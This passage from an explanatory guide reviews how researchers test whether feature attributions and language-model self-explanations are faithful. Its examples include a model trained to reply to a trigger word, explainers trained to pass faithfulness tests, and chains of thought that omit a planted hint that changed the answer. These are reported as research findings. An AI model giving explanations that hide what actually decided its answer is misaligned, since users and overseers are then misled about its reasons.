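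If an explanation has a stated reference, the test should use the same one. Otherwise it tests a different claim. This rule doesn't help a tester compare methods with different references, because any replacement may favour one of them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour, partly to avoid the black that Integrated Gradients commonly uses as its reference. This removes Integrated Gradients' advantage, but the average colour may still favour another method.

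In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the standard image classifier ResNet50. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

Picard and colleagues also showed that the problem exists in linear models. Replacing a feature with zero changes the score by its weight times its value, so the best ranking follows that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by half the weight on average, whatever the feature's value, so the best ranking depends on the weights alone. They state that the largest weights should then come first, but their own formula implies the reverse, since adding a positive amount to a feature with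 a positive weight raises the score. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking depends on how the features are changed.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A replacement can also produce an input unlike those in the training data, such as a photograph with scattered grey squares or an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. Training does not ensure that the model behaves sensibly on such inputs. If the score falls, the removed feature may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the unusual input. An explanation can then do well on the test because blanking out its top pixels happens to leave a disruptive pattern. It can also do badly because the replacement itself pushes the model toward the original output.

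A network may treat a grey or black patch as content, even though people tend to see it as empty. Picard and colleagues gave their classifier images made up entirely of replacement values, and it assigned them to a class with high confidence for most kinds of replacement.

Insertion is more exposed to this problem than deletion, because it starts from a fully replaced image. Judging by the network's internal activity, about 80% of the insertion score on average came from images unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion still ranked the attribution methods more consistently than deletion did across 11 replacements. Picard and colleagues think this consistency is misleading, and that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring the image back to something the network recognises. Earlier researchers had found that subtracting one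 score from the other gave a stable measure, but the difference varied when Picard and colleagues tried a wider range of replacements.

A good replacement would remove information and keep the input realistic, but the existing ones did one at the expense of the other. Software that fills gaps with realistic scenery can put back the information the test removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, a deletion test removes the snow first, and the software then fills the gap with snow.

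As a remedy, Picard and colleagues propose making a special image for each model. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that the network has no evidence for any class, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail found in real photographs. The tester then uses pieces of this image as replacements. These replacements removed more information than the usual ones and stayed closer to the training data. This is encouraging, but they designed the image to do well on much the same quantities that they used to judge it. They did not show that testing with it ranks attribution methods more accurately.

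For tables of data, a tester can draw replacement values from real rows and replace closely related features together, as when grouping features for SHAP. It also helps to run the test with several defensible replacements. The choice of replacement matters less if the explanation beats random rankings with all of them, but if it does so with only one, the tester should report which one.

### Removing features and retraining

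In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to address the problem that altered inputs can be unlike the data a model was trained on. The tester computes an explanation for every example in the training and test data, replaces the top-ranked 10% of features in each, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The tester repeats this for larger percentages and for random rankings. Because the new model is trained on examples with replaced values, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. If accuracy falls faster than with random removal, the explanation has identified features that carry information about the answer.

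*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats retraining as a variant of the same general test, but retraining, as in ROAR, shows whether the removed features held information that the rest of the data lacks, not whether the original model used them. For example, the earlier model uses income and ignores an exact copy of it, so an explanation that ranks income first is correct. If the tester removes income and retrains, the new model can use the copy and lose no accuracy, which makes the correct explanation look worthless.

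The pattern of removals can also reveal the answer. If an explanation tends to remove income for people who defaulted and postcode for those who did not, the new model can learn to predict default from which value is missing. Retraining also takes time. Testing three explanation methods and a random ranking at five removal percentages, with five training runs for each combination, would mean training 100 new models.

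### Tests of tools for lenders

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) ran two tests on explanation tools for lenders in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a collaboration between FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above a 10% cut-off. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each identified four features behind each refusal.

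For the perturbation test, the researchers changed the four features that the tool had identified and measured the fall in the predicted probability of default. They moved numerical features by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data. They switched yes-or-no features to the other value and changed categorical features to a different category at random. For comparison, they made the same kinds of changes to four random features, and to the features most closely correlated with those the tool had identified.

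The other test avoided impossible inputs by using real people instead of altered records. For each refused applicant, the researchers found another with nearly the same values on the four named features. If the model would accept that person, something other than the four features must have contributed to the refusal. However, people who match on four features are often similar in related ways, so a feature can pass the test because it is correlated with the real reason.

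The averages for the complex models, which used hundreds of features, were as follows.

| | SHAP, four largest positive values | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted probability of default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Refused applicants who would then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Similar applicants whom the model would accept (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |

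The SHAP tools in the table also beat the correlated features every time, but details of the method mattered. Some ranked features by absolute size, which can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the model would have accepted 24% of similar applicants.

With a simple logistic regression model, the perturbation result was reversed, and LIME did better than SHAP. Changing the features that LIME named lowered the probability of default by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for those that SHAP named. SHAP still did better in the comparison of similar applicants. A lender therefore can't assume that the best tool for one model will be the best for another.

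The perturbation test also measured two abilities at once, identifying important features and identifying which direction of change would help the applicant. The companies reported this direction, so a tool could name an important feature and still fail by getting the direction wrong. The researchers used SHAP to set the direction for the random and correlated features that LIME had to beat, which may account for part of LIME's poor result.

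Changing the features picked by even the best tool would have led to approval for only 15% of the refused applicants. Blattner and colleagues suggest that changing four features out of hundreds can rarely move a score by much, and that many applicants were far above the cut-off. They also acknowledge that nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals. Their tests could therefore show that some tools did better than others and better than chance, but not that any tool had found the most important features.

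### Faithfulness and plausibility in tests on text

For text, the tester can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared the two methods on a language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Replacing the top-ranked words with a mask symbol lowered the probability less than deleting them did. Delaunay attributes this to the symbol being unfamiliar to the model. Deletion has a weakness too, since removing "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

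Delaunay reports faithfulness and plausibility separately, so readers can see when they conflict. The audit applied several attribution methods to 100 texts: 60 pairs of sentences in which people had highlighted the important words, and 40 invented notes about emergency patients that contained known warning signs. Testing each model took about 120,000 runs.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each word alone and records the fall in probability. On the smallest model in its family, leave-one-out looked the most plausible. Of its top-ranked words, 59% matched the human highlights and 55% fell within the warning signs, compared with 57% and 48% for KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP did clearly better on the faithfulness tests, so choosing between the two by agreement with people would have meant picking the less faithful method.

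In one note, for example, a patient has sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and the model gives a 98.7% probability that the case is urgent. Either sign alone keeps the probability high, so removing any single word changes it by less than one percentage point. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "glasses" and "insistence" among its top five words. KernelSHAP removes words in groups, and its top five include "slurred", "sudden" and "droop".

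The audit also compared SHAP values for the probability with SHAP values for the log-odds. In all six decision models tested, each version did slightly better when the test used the same scale as that version, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A comparison between explanations on different scales may therefore favour the one whose scale matches the test's.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split on film reviews. DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores, and SHAP agreed best with human highlights. The faithfulness tests used "soft" removal, which blanks out a random part of each word's numerical representation. The size of the part depends on the word's attribution, so two explanations that rank the words identically can remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with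 Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can penalise some methods unfairly, and adjusts the scores for the amount of information each explanation is expected to remove.

### A test inside a language model

A tester can also change a model's internal activity instead of its inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, a word they also use for a model's inputs.

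Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these patterns whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They computed SHAP values for the probe, then strengthened each of 116 patterns inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

Patterns with larger average SHAP values tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither differed significantly from zero. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural network probe. This supports the earlier point that agreement between methods doesn't establish faithfulness.

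The results are limited evidence about SHAP itself, because the SHAP values explained the probe and the test measured GPT-2. The values were exact for the linear probe, so a poor match may only mean that GPT-2 uses the patterns differently from the probe. Averaging the SHAP values also removes most of the information about direction. A pattern has positive values in some sentences and negative values in others, and these cancel out almost completely over sentences like those in the reference data. The linear probe's weights keep their signs, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

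SHAP values for individual sentences predicted direction somewhat better than the averages did. Among the patterns active in a sentence, the correlations were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Both correlations are still too weak for a probe's SHAP values to reliably predict how changing a pattern will steer the language model.

### Training an explainer to pass the test

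If a test scores explanations, a developer can train a neural network to produce explanations that score well. Møller and colleagues did this with deletion and insertion curves. Their network ranks the pixels of a photograph. At each training step, software keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, and the network learns to choose pixels that keep the classifier's original answer probable.

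On 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, the trained explainer's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.494 on average. The average difference for RISE, an older method that tests many partly hidden copies of each image, was 0.422. The trained explainer ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on the fourth, where RISE ranked first. RISE runs the classifier on every new photograph, whereas the trained explainer predicts a ranking from its earlier training. Møller and colleagues think this is why the trained explainer sometimes picks the wrong part of the image.

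Such training is fine if the explanation is meant only to show that removing pixels in this order makes the classifier's score fall quickly. In the loan example, a developer could try all 24 orders and keep the best, and the result would be correct for the chosen replacement. Training becomes a problem when people take a high test score as evidence that the explanation describes how the model treats ordinary inputs. It may find pixels whose removal lowers the classifier's score only because the classifier reacts oddly to half-blank photographs, and the test would miss this because it uses half-blank photographs too.

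Results from other tests are therefore more informative, provided the tests really are different. Møller and colleagues report that three methods kept the same order whether the replacement was noise, black or a blur, but their explainer had trained on all three replacements. To show that the explainer depends on the classifier and does not just outline objects, they also scrambled the classifier's weights, and the explainer's rankings became almost unrelated to the originals. But the explainer takes the classifier's internal activity as its input, so scrambling the weights would disrupt its rankings whatever it had learned.

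Guo and colleagues used ten measures of faithfulness to train an explainer. They generated explanations with existing methods, discarded those that scored worse on the measures, and trained the explainer on the rest. They also rewarded it for a high correlation between predicted and actual changes in the output. They report that the explainer had the highest overall faithfulness across 12 tasks on the same ten measures.

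They also offer a proof that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten measures, and describe it as a theoretical substitute for the missing ground truth. The proof assumes that some attribution ranks every possible group of features correctly, which can be false, as it is with the duplicate debt records. Removing the late payment alone lowers the score by 30, and removing one debt record alone doesn't change it, so the late payment needs a larger number than either debt record. But removing both debt records lowers the score by 60, and removing one of them together with the late payment lowers it by only 30, so the other debt record needs a larger number than the late payment. No attribution can satisfy both conditions, so for a model like this, training on many measures produces a compromise between them.

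Once trained, Guo and colleagues' explainer doesn't run the model, so if a lender updates its model and keeps the old explainer, applicants will receive explanations of a model that is no longer in use. The lender would need to retrain the explainer with each update. It should also keep some measures and replacement values out of the training for testing, and try the explainer on a model whose true reasons the lender already knows.

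## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Testers who use perturbation tests have to judge an explanation without knowing what the correct one would be. A known-answer test avoids this problem by using a model for which the tester has already established, by other means, how it relies on its features. The tester can then check the explanation against what is known. Such a model can be made by randomising a trained network so that it loses what it learned, writing a simple model by hand, or training a model to depend on a planted clue.

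### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If random numbers replace them, the network's outputs become meaningless, and an accurate explanation of those outputs should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*:

1. Compute a heatmap for an image with the trained network.
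2. Replace the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output.
3. Compute the heatmap for the same image again after each layer.
4. Measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the original.

In a companion test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

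Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided backpropagation traces a score back through the network and discards negative signals on the way, and Guided GradCAM combines this method with GradCAM. The heatmaps from both methods hardly changed, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

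The failed heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image and keeps only the positive results. The gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby positions gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout a plain patch of sky but changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline stands out even if the filter is random. A viewer who sees the outline may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird.

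In the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions soon lost any relation to the originals. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies by the pixel values. Suppose two background pixels have the value 0 and two bird pixels have the value 9. With trained weights of 1, 2, 3 and −1, multiplying gives 0, 0, 27 and −9. Random weights of −2, 4, −1 and 2 give 0, 0, −9 and 18. Both heatmaps show the bird, but its signs are reversed in the second.

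Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. When they left out the multiplication, the heatmaps looked random from the third randomised layer onward. On text, the attributions changed whether or not they included it. SHAP values computed with a single reference row also keep some of the input's structure, because a feature that equals its reference value gets 0 whatever the weights are. That zero is correct, so a tester should compare signs and rankings as well as the picture's overall look.

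### Why a good method can fail and noise can pass

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives the example of handwritten digits on blank backgrounds. The digit is the only thing in each image, so a trained network's heatmap should highlight it, and a random network's heatmap may well highlight it too. Similar heatmaps therefore don't show that the method ignores the model.

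Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to depend on different parts of the image from a random one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because its heatmaps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Plain gradients passed as well, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

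This shows that guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. The finding doesn't help a developer whose images each contain one centred object, because the heatmap may still look the same for a trained network and a random one. The developer could run the test on both the real task and a two-object version of it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a more basic fault in these checks. The usual similarity measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is close to its lowest when two heatmaps are unrelated noise. A method that outputs random dots would therefore get an excellent score.

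Binder and colleagues also showed that accurate heatmaps should keep some similarity to the originals when a network is randomised. Randomising from the output backward leaves the earlier layers intact for a while. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so an accurate heatmap leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In perturbation tests on three networks, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods that beat it in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test is unsuitable for ranking explanation methods.

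Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the heatmaps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original heatmap, ê is the heatmap after randomisation, and ξ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the attributions spread over different values. A heatmap of pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was consistently best.

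A careful test also needs a control and more than one measure of similarity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on weather-forecasting networks, randomises all the weights at once with five random seeds and, as a control, compares the random networks' explanations with one another. These resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's explanations, which is good evidence that the trained network's explanations reflect training. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on medical images, two measures gave conflicting results for one method. Its heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which alone would look like a clear failure, but the top 10% of image regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparison with randomised networks for interpretability research in general, and reports that it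 removed some false discoveries.

A method passes this test if its explanation changes when the model changes, but both explanations can still be wrong. SHAP values are calculated from the model's own outputs, so for them the test is most useful for catching software mistakes, such as a chart that still shows values for last month's model. A lender can shuffle the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels, retrain the model and check that the chart changes.

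### Explaining a model written by hand

Simple handwritten models allow a stricter test, because the tester can calculate the correct attributions on paper and compare them with the explanation software's output. The loan model 10 + 20D + 40DL can serve as a test case. For an applicant with all three features set and a reference with none, SHAP software should return 40 for debt, 20 for late payments and 0 for postcode.

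The calculation on paper has to define a feature's contribution in the same way as the explanation. If a tester instead used the drop in score when each feature is removed alone, which is 60 for debt and 40 for late payments, they would mark exact SHAP values as wrong.

*XAI-Units* automates such tests with small neural networks, each built by hand to show one kind of behaviour. Every method was almost perfect on a plain weighted sum. Two methods that estimate Shapley values differed on a network that computes a logical AND, which is true only if all its inputs are. Shapley value sampling had a mean squared error of 0.010, and KernelSHAP had 0.355. Because both estimate the same values, the gap probably comes from estimation error rather than from Shapley's way of dividing credit.

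The benchmark also exposed a software fault. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class's score, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get an attribution of 0. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used Captum library, gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. The developers traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case, and correcting it brought the error to 0. On a network trained to do the same task, the error had been only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone could have missed the fault.

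*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested explanation methods on thousands of formulas that are sums of separate terms, some of which involve several features. SHAP came closest to the true contributions, often by several orders of magnitude, and LIME did poorly. These formulas suit SHAP, since it recovers every term exactly if each involves only one feature. All the methods became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions, so they may be unreliable for models with hundreds of inputs.

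### Planting a shortcut

A handwritten rule is much simpler than a network that has learned from photographs. To get a known answer for a trained network, researchers plant a shortcut, a clue that gives away the label but has nothing to do with the real task. The test has five steps:

1. Add a mark to the training images of one class, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of young children.
2. Train one model on the marked images and another on clean ones.
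3. Add the mark to new images that each model assigns to other classes, and count how many switch to the marked class.
4. Compute explanations from both models, for images with and without the mark.
5. Check that the explanation highlights the mark for the model that uses it and does not for the clean model.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with three shortcuts: a tag, a stripe and a blurred background. For step 3 they calculated

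$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{images that switch to the marked class}}{\text{unmarked images first assigned to another class}}$$

They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. They then used SSIM to compare each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The results below are for a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays.

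| Similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row suggests that the methods can find a visible shortcut. The bottom row shows that they also highlight the tag when the model ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background.

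A developer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On those images, the heatmaps from the two bone-age models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but the developer can't tell from a difference which model is faulty. Heatmaps from two clean networks trained from different random starts might differ as much.

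Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that used a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation, so people who saw an explanation were less keen but did not reject the model. Among people warned about possible shortcuts, only those who saw a concept-based explanation rejected it, with a median of 2. This type of explanation measures how much a model depends on a concept someone has named in advance, so it can only find a shortcut that somebody already suspects.

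Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that heatmaps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They first showed that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. On simple images with a planted stripe, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scores depend heavily on the set-up.

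Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier to tell from a model's explanations whether it used the shortcut. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for added noise, where guessing would give 50%. For unmarked images from the shortcut's class, it was right 84%, 90% and 86% of the time.

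The information is therefore present even in images without the mark. But the classifier learned from 140 models whose faults Cardozo and colleagues already knew, and all the faulty ones used the same shortcut. A developer who has one model and does not suspect a fault has nothing to train such a classifier on, so the result does not overturn the finding about people.

More recent tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts a patch on different fractions of the dog pictures in a training set, then checks the model's reliance on the patch by adding it to pictures of ships. As the fraction rose, the model misclassified more of the patched ships, and more of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses eleven levels, from no marked images to all of them, and measures how much relying on the shortcut lowers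 the model's accuracy. As that reliance grew, the paper's own explanation method gave less weight to the real content of the images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. An explanation method that always highlights anything conspicuous is less likely to pass a graded test. But a high correlation shows only that the attributions change in the right direction, not that they are the right size.

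### Knowing the data is not knowing the model

Testers most often skip the third step, confirming that the model uses the mark. Planting a mark makes it available to the model, but the model may learn something else that works equally well. In the earlier income example, the data contain two identical records, and a model can use either one. A tester who planted the second record and assumed that the model had learned it could reject a correct explanation.

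*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that affect the trained model's output. Only a comparison with the second set can show whether an explanation is faithful. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a package that plants patterns in time series, uses their positions as the correct answer but acknowledges that the model may rely on other features.

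*XAI-Units* reports a result that is hard to interpret without this check. Its image test places shapes on textured backgrounds, balanced so that the background gives no clue to the label. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for one type of network, but only about 70% did for a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer. The transformer might really use the background, as the paper suggests, or the explanations might be wrong. Swapping the backgrounds and checking whether the output changes would help to settle which.

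A second test in *XAI-Units* uses a language model trained to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears. A method that removes each part of the prompt in turn put only 8% of the attribution on the trigger, but 100% in a version of the model trained to respond more reliably. With Shapley value sampling, the share rose from 6% to 67%. Someone who tested only the first version might have blamed the explanation methods for low scores caused by the model's imperfect training.

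Researchers can make the same mistake when they train a model to produce heatmaps that match a doctor's outline of a tumour. Akter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that a better match does not show that the model relies more on the tumour.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) offers an easy first check that uses existing examples. Suppose "free" is common in spam. The tester compares how often the model mistakes legitimate messages for spam when they contain the word and when they don't. If the model flags 40 of 200 messages with the word (20%) but 100 of 2,000 without it (5%), it may be relying on "free". Other words that often appear with "free" could also explain the difference, so *UNMASK* follows this check with edited messages.

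Even a confirmed shortcut may not fully explain a model's predictions. A spurious score of 0.9 shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but not that the model ignores the bones when the tag is present. Yet Adebayo and colleagues' ideal heatmap attributes the prediction entirely to the tag, so a heatmap that highlighted both tag and bones would score lower even if it were right. Removing the tag from tagged images, and separately hiding the bones, would show how much each contributes.

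Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure the right answer on the trained model instead of assuming it. For tabular data, they lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in output. This measures the slope near the input, whereas SHAP values measure the difference from a reference. For an input far from the model's decision threshold, such a small step may barely change the output, even though SHAP correctly divides a large difference from the reference among the features. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested, but this mismatch may explain some of SHAP's shortfall.

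### Testing the faithfulness measures themselves

Known answers can also show whether a measure of faithfulness works. The tester takes pairs of explanations, one known to be good and one known to be bad, and counts how often the measure prefers the good one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on this idea, which Chan and colleagues introduced for feature attributions in 2022 under the name diagnosticity:

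$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[F(u_i)>F(v_i)\bigr]$$

Here F is the measure, uᵢ is the good explanation in pair i, vᵢ is the bad one, and the bracket equals 1 if the measure ranks them correctly. A measure that ranked the pairs at random would score 0.5. The 2025 paper extends the test to explanations in ordinary language by editing the information stored in a model.

The earlier applicant with four features shows how much the result depends on the test's settings. Relative to zero, the features are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, so the correct ranking is known, and there are 23 wrong ones. When the deletion curve replaces features with zero, the correct ranking scores better than all 23, so D = 1. When it replaces them with the typical customer's values, the correct ranking scores better than only one of the 23, ties with two and scores worse than the other 20, so D is about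 0.04. A published score for "deletion" is therefore weak evidence about a deletion test with other settings.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that can beat leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. The review also finds that insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD (a test related to ROAR that avoids retraining) rank explanation methods differently. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four studies that checked sets of measures, and say all four found many widely used measures unreliable and unstable. They attribute this to the lack of an outside reference to check the measures against.

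Disagreement between two measures is weaker evidence against them than a top score for Fake-CAM, because the measures can test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. A fair check therefore uses pairs of explanations that differ on the claim the measure is meant to test. The bad explanations should also be hard to spot. Random numbers are easy to tell from a good explanation, so a developer should include near misses, such as the correct attributions with two features swapped, or an accurate explanation of a different model.

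### From built models to deployed ones

*XAI-Units* acknowledges that results on handmade networks may not hold for real ones, and its figures show this. On a task where some features cancel out others, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handmade network and 0.060 on a trained one. The paper suggests that the handmade network blocks the gradients completely, while training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The same explanation method can therefore score quite differently on two networks that do nearly the same job.

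Failing a test on a small model is stronger evidence about how software will do on larger models than passing one. If software gives the wrong SHAP values for a three-feature formula, and the tester has used the right definition and reference, there is little reason to trust it on a model with 300 features. Software that gets the formula right may still fail on the larger model, where it has far more groups of features to sample.

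The planted-shortcut studies above are also mostly about images, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP. A lender learns more from planting a shortcut in its own data and retraining its own type of model. It could give a made-up branch code to 90% of the customers who defaulted and 10% of those who repaid. After retraining, it would add the code to other applicants' records to see whether their predicted risk rises, and check whether the SHAP values show the code's influence. Repeating this with 70% and 30%, then 55% and 45%, would show how weak a shortcut can become before the SHAP values stop revealing it. The shortcuts in the lender's real data may be weaker still, or may consist of several features that predict default only in combination.

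## Testing what a language model says about its own reasons

A language model can explain its answers without attribution software. If a user asks why it recommended refusing a loan, it can write a paragraph about the applicant's late payments. These self-explanations are easy to read, but it is hard to check whether they give the model's actual reasons.

A tester who knows the model, the reference data and the rule for absent features can calculate what a SHAP value should be. There is no such calculation for a prose explanation, which may also make an even vaguer claim than a list of features does. For example, "The applicant's late payments were a concern" could mean only that lenders usually mention late payments. The problem is worse because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce a sensible reason for almost any answer, however it reached that answer. Using a language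 model to reword SHAP values is less risky in this respect, because a tester can compare the wording with the values.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of self-explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after giving its answer, too late to affect it. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes first and then uses as input when it writes the answer, so the steps can affect the result. But a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, or argue for an answer the model would have given anyway.

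### Tests with planted hints

The best-known early tests add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, the tester counts the chain as unfaithful. A 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues made these tests prominent. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) got the usual result with three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it.

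Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. As evidence, they sampled many chains for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. When they hid the hint in metadata or marked the answer with black squares, sampling more chains made little difference.

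This is a reasonable defence of chains of thought as a research tool, but it doesn't help a user who sees only one of the 16. If that chain leaves out the hint that changed the answer, the user will misunderstand the answer whether we call the chain "incomplete" or "unfaithful". A US lender could not rely on the distinction either, because a credit denial notice must not leave out a principal reason.

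A model's faithfulness on questions with planted hints may also be a poor guide to its faithfulness on other questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write chains of thought that let another model predict their answers. The other model's score for detecting the influence of planted hints rose by 35 points, but its accuracy at predicting answers to ordinary variations of a question rose by only 2.

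### Predicting the model's other answers

A more general test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate it with two patients who differ only in age. A model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other, so age affected its answer. An observer who has read an accurate explanation of the first diagnosis should be better able to predict the model's answer for the other patient.

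The observer sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, then predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. This is a form of forward simulation, which researchers also run with people. The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain, and Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest rise possible:

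$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed a net 30% of the errors. Out of 100 predictions, the observer might have corrected nine errors and made no new ones, or corrected 15 and made six new ones.

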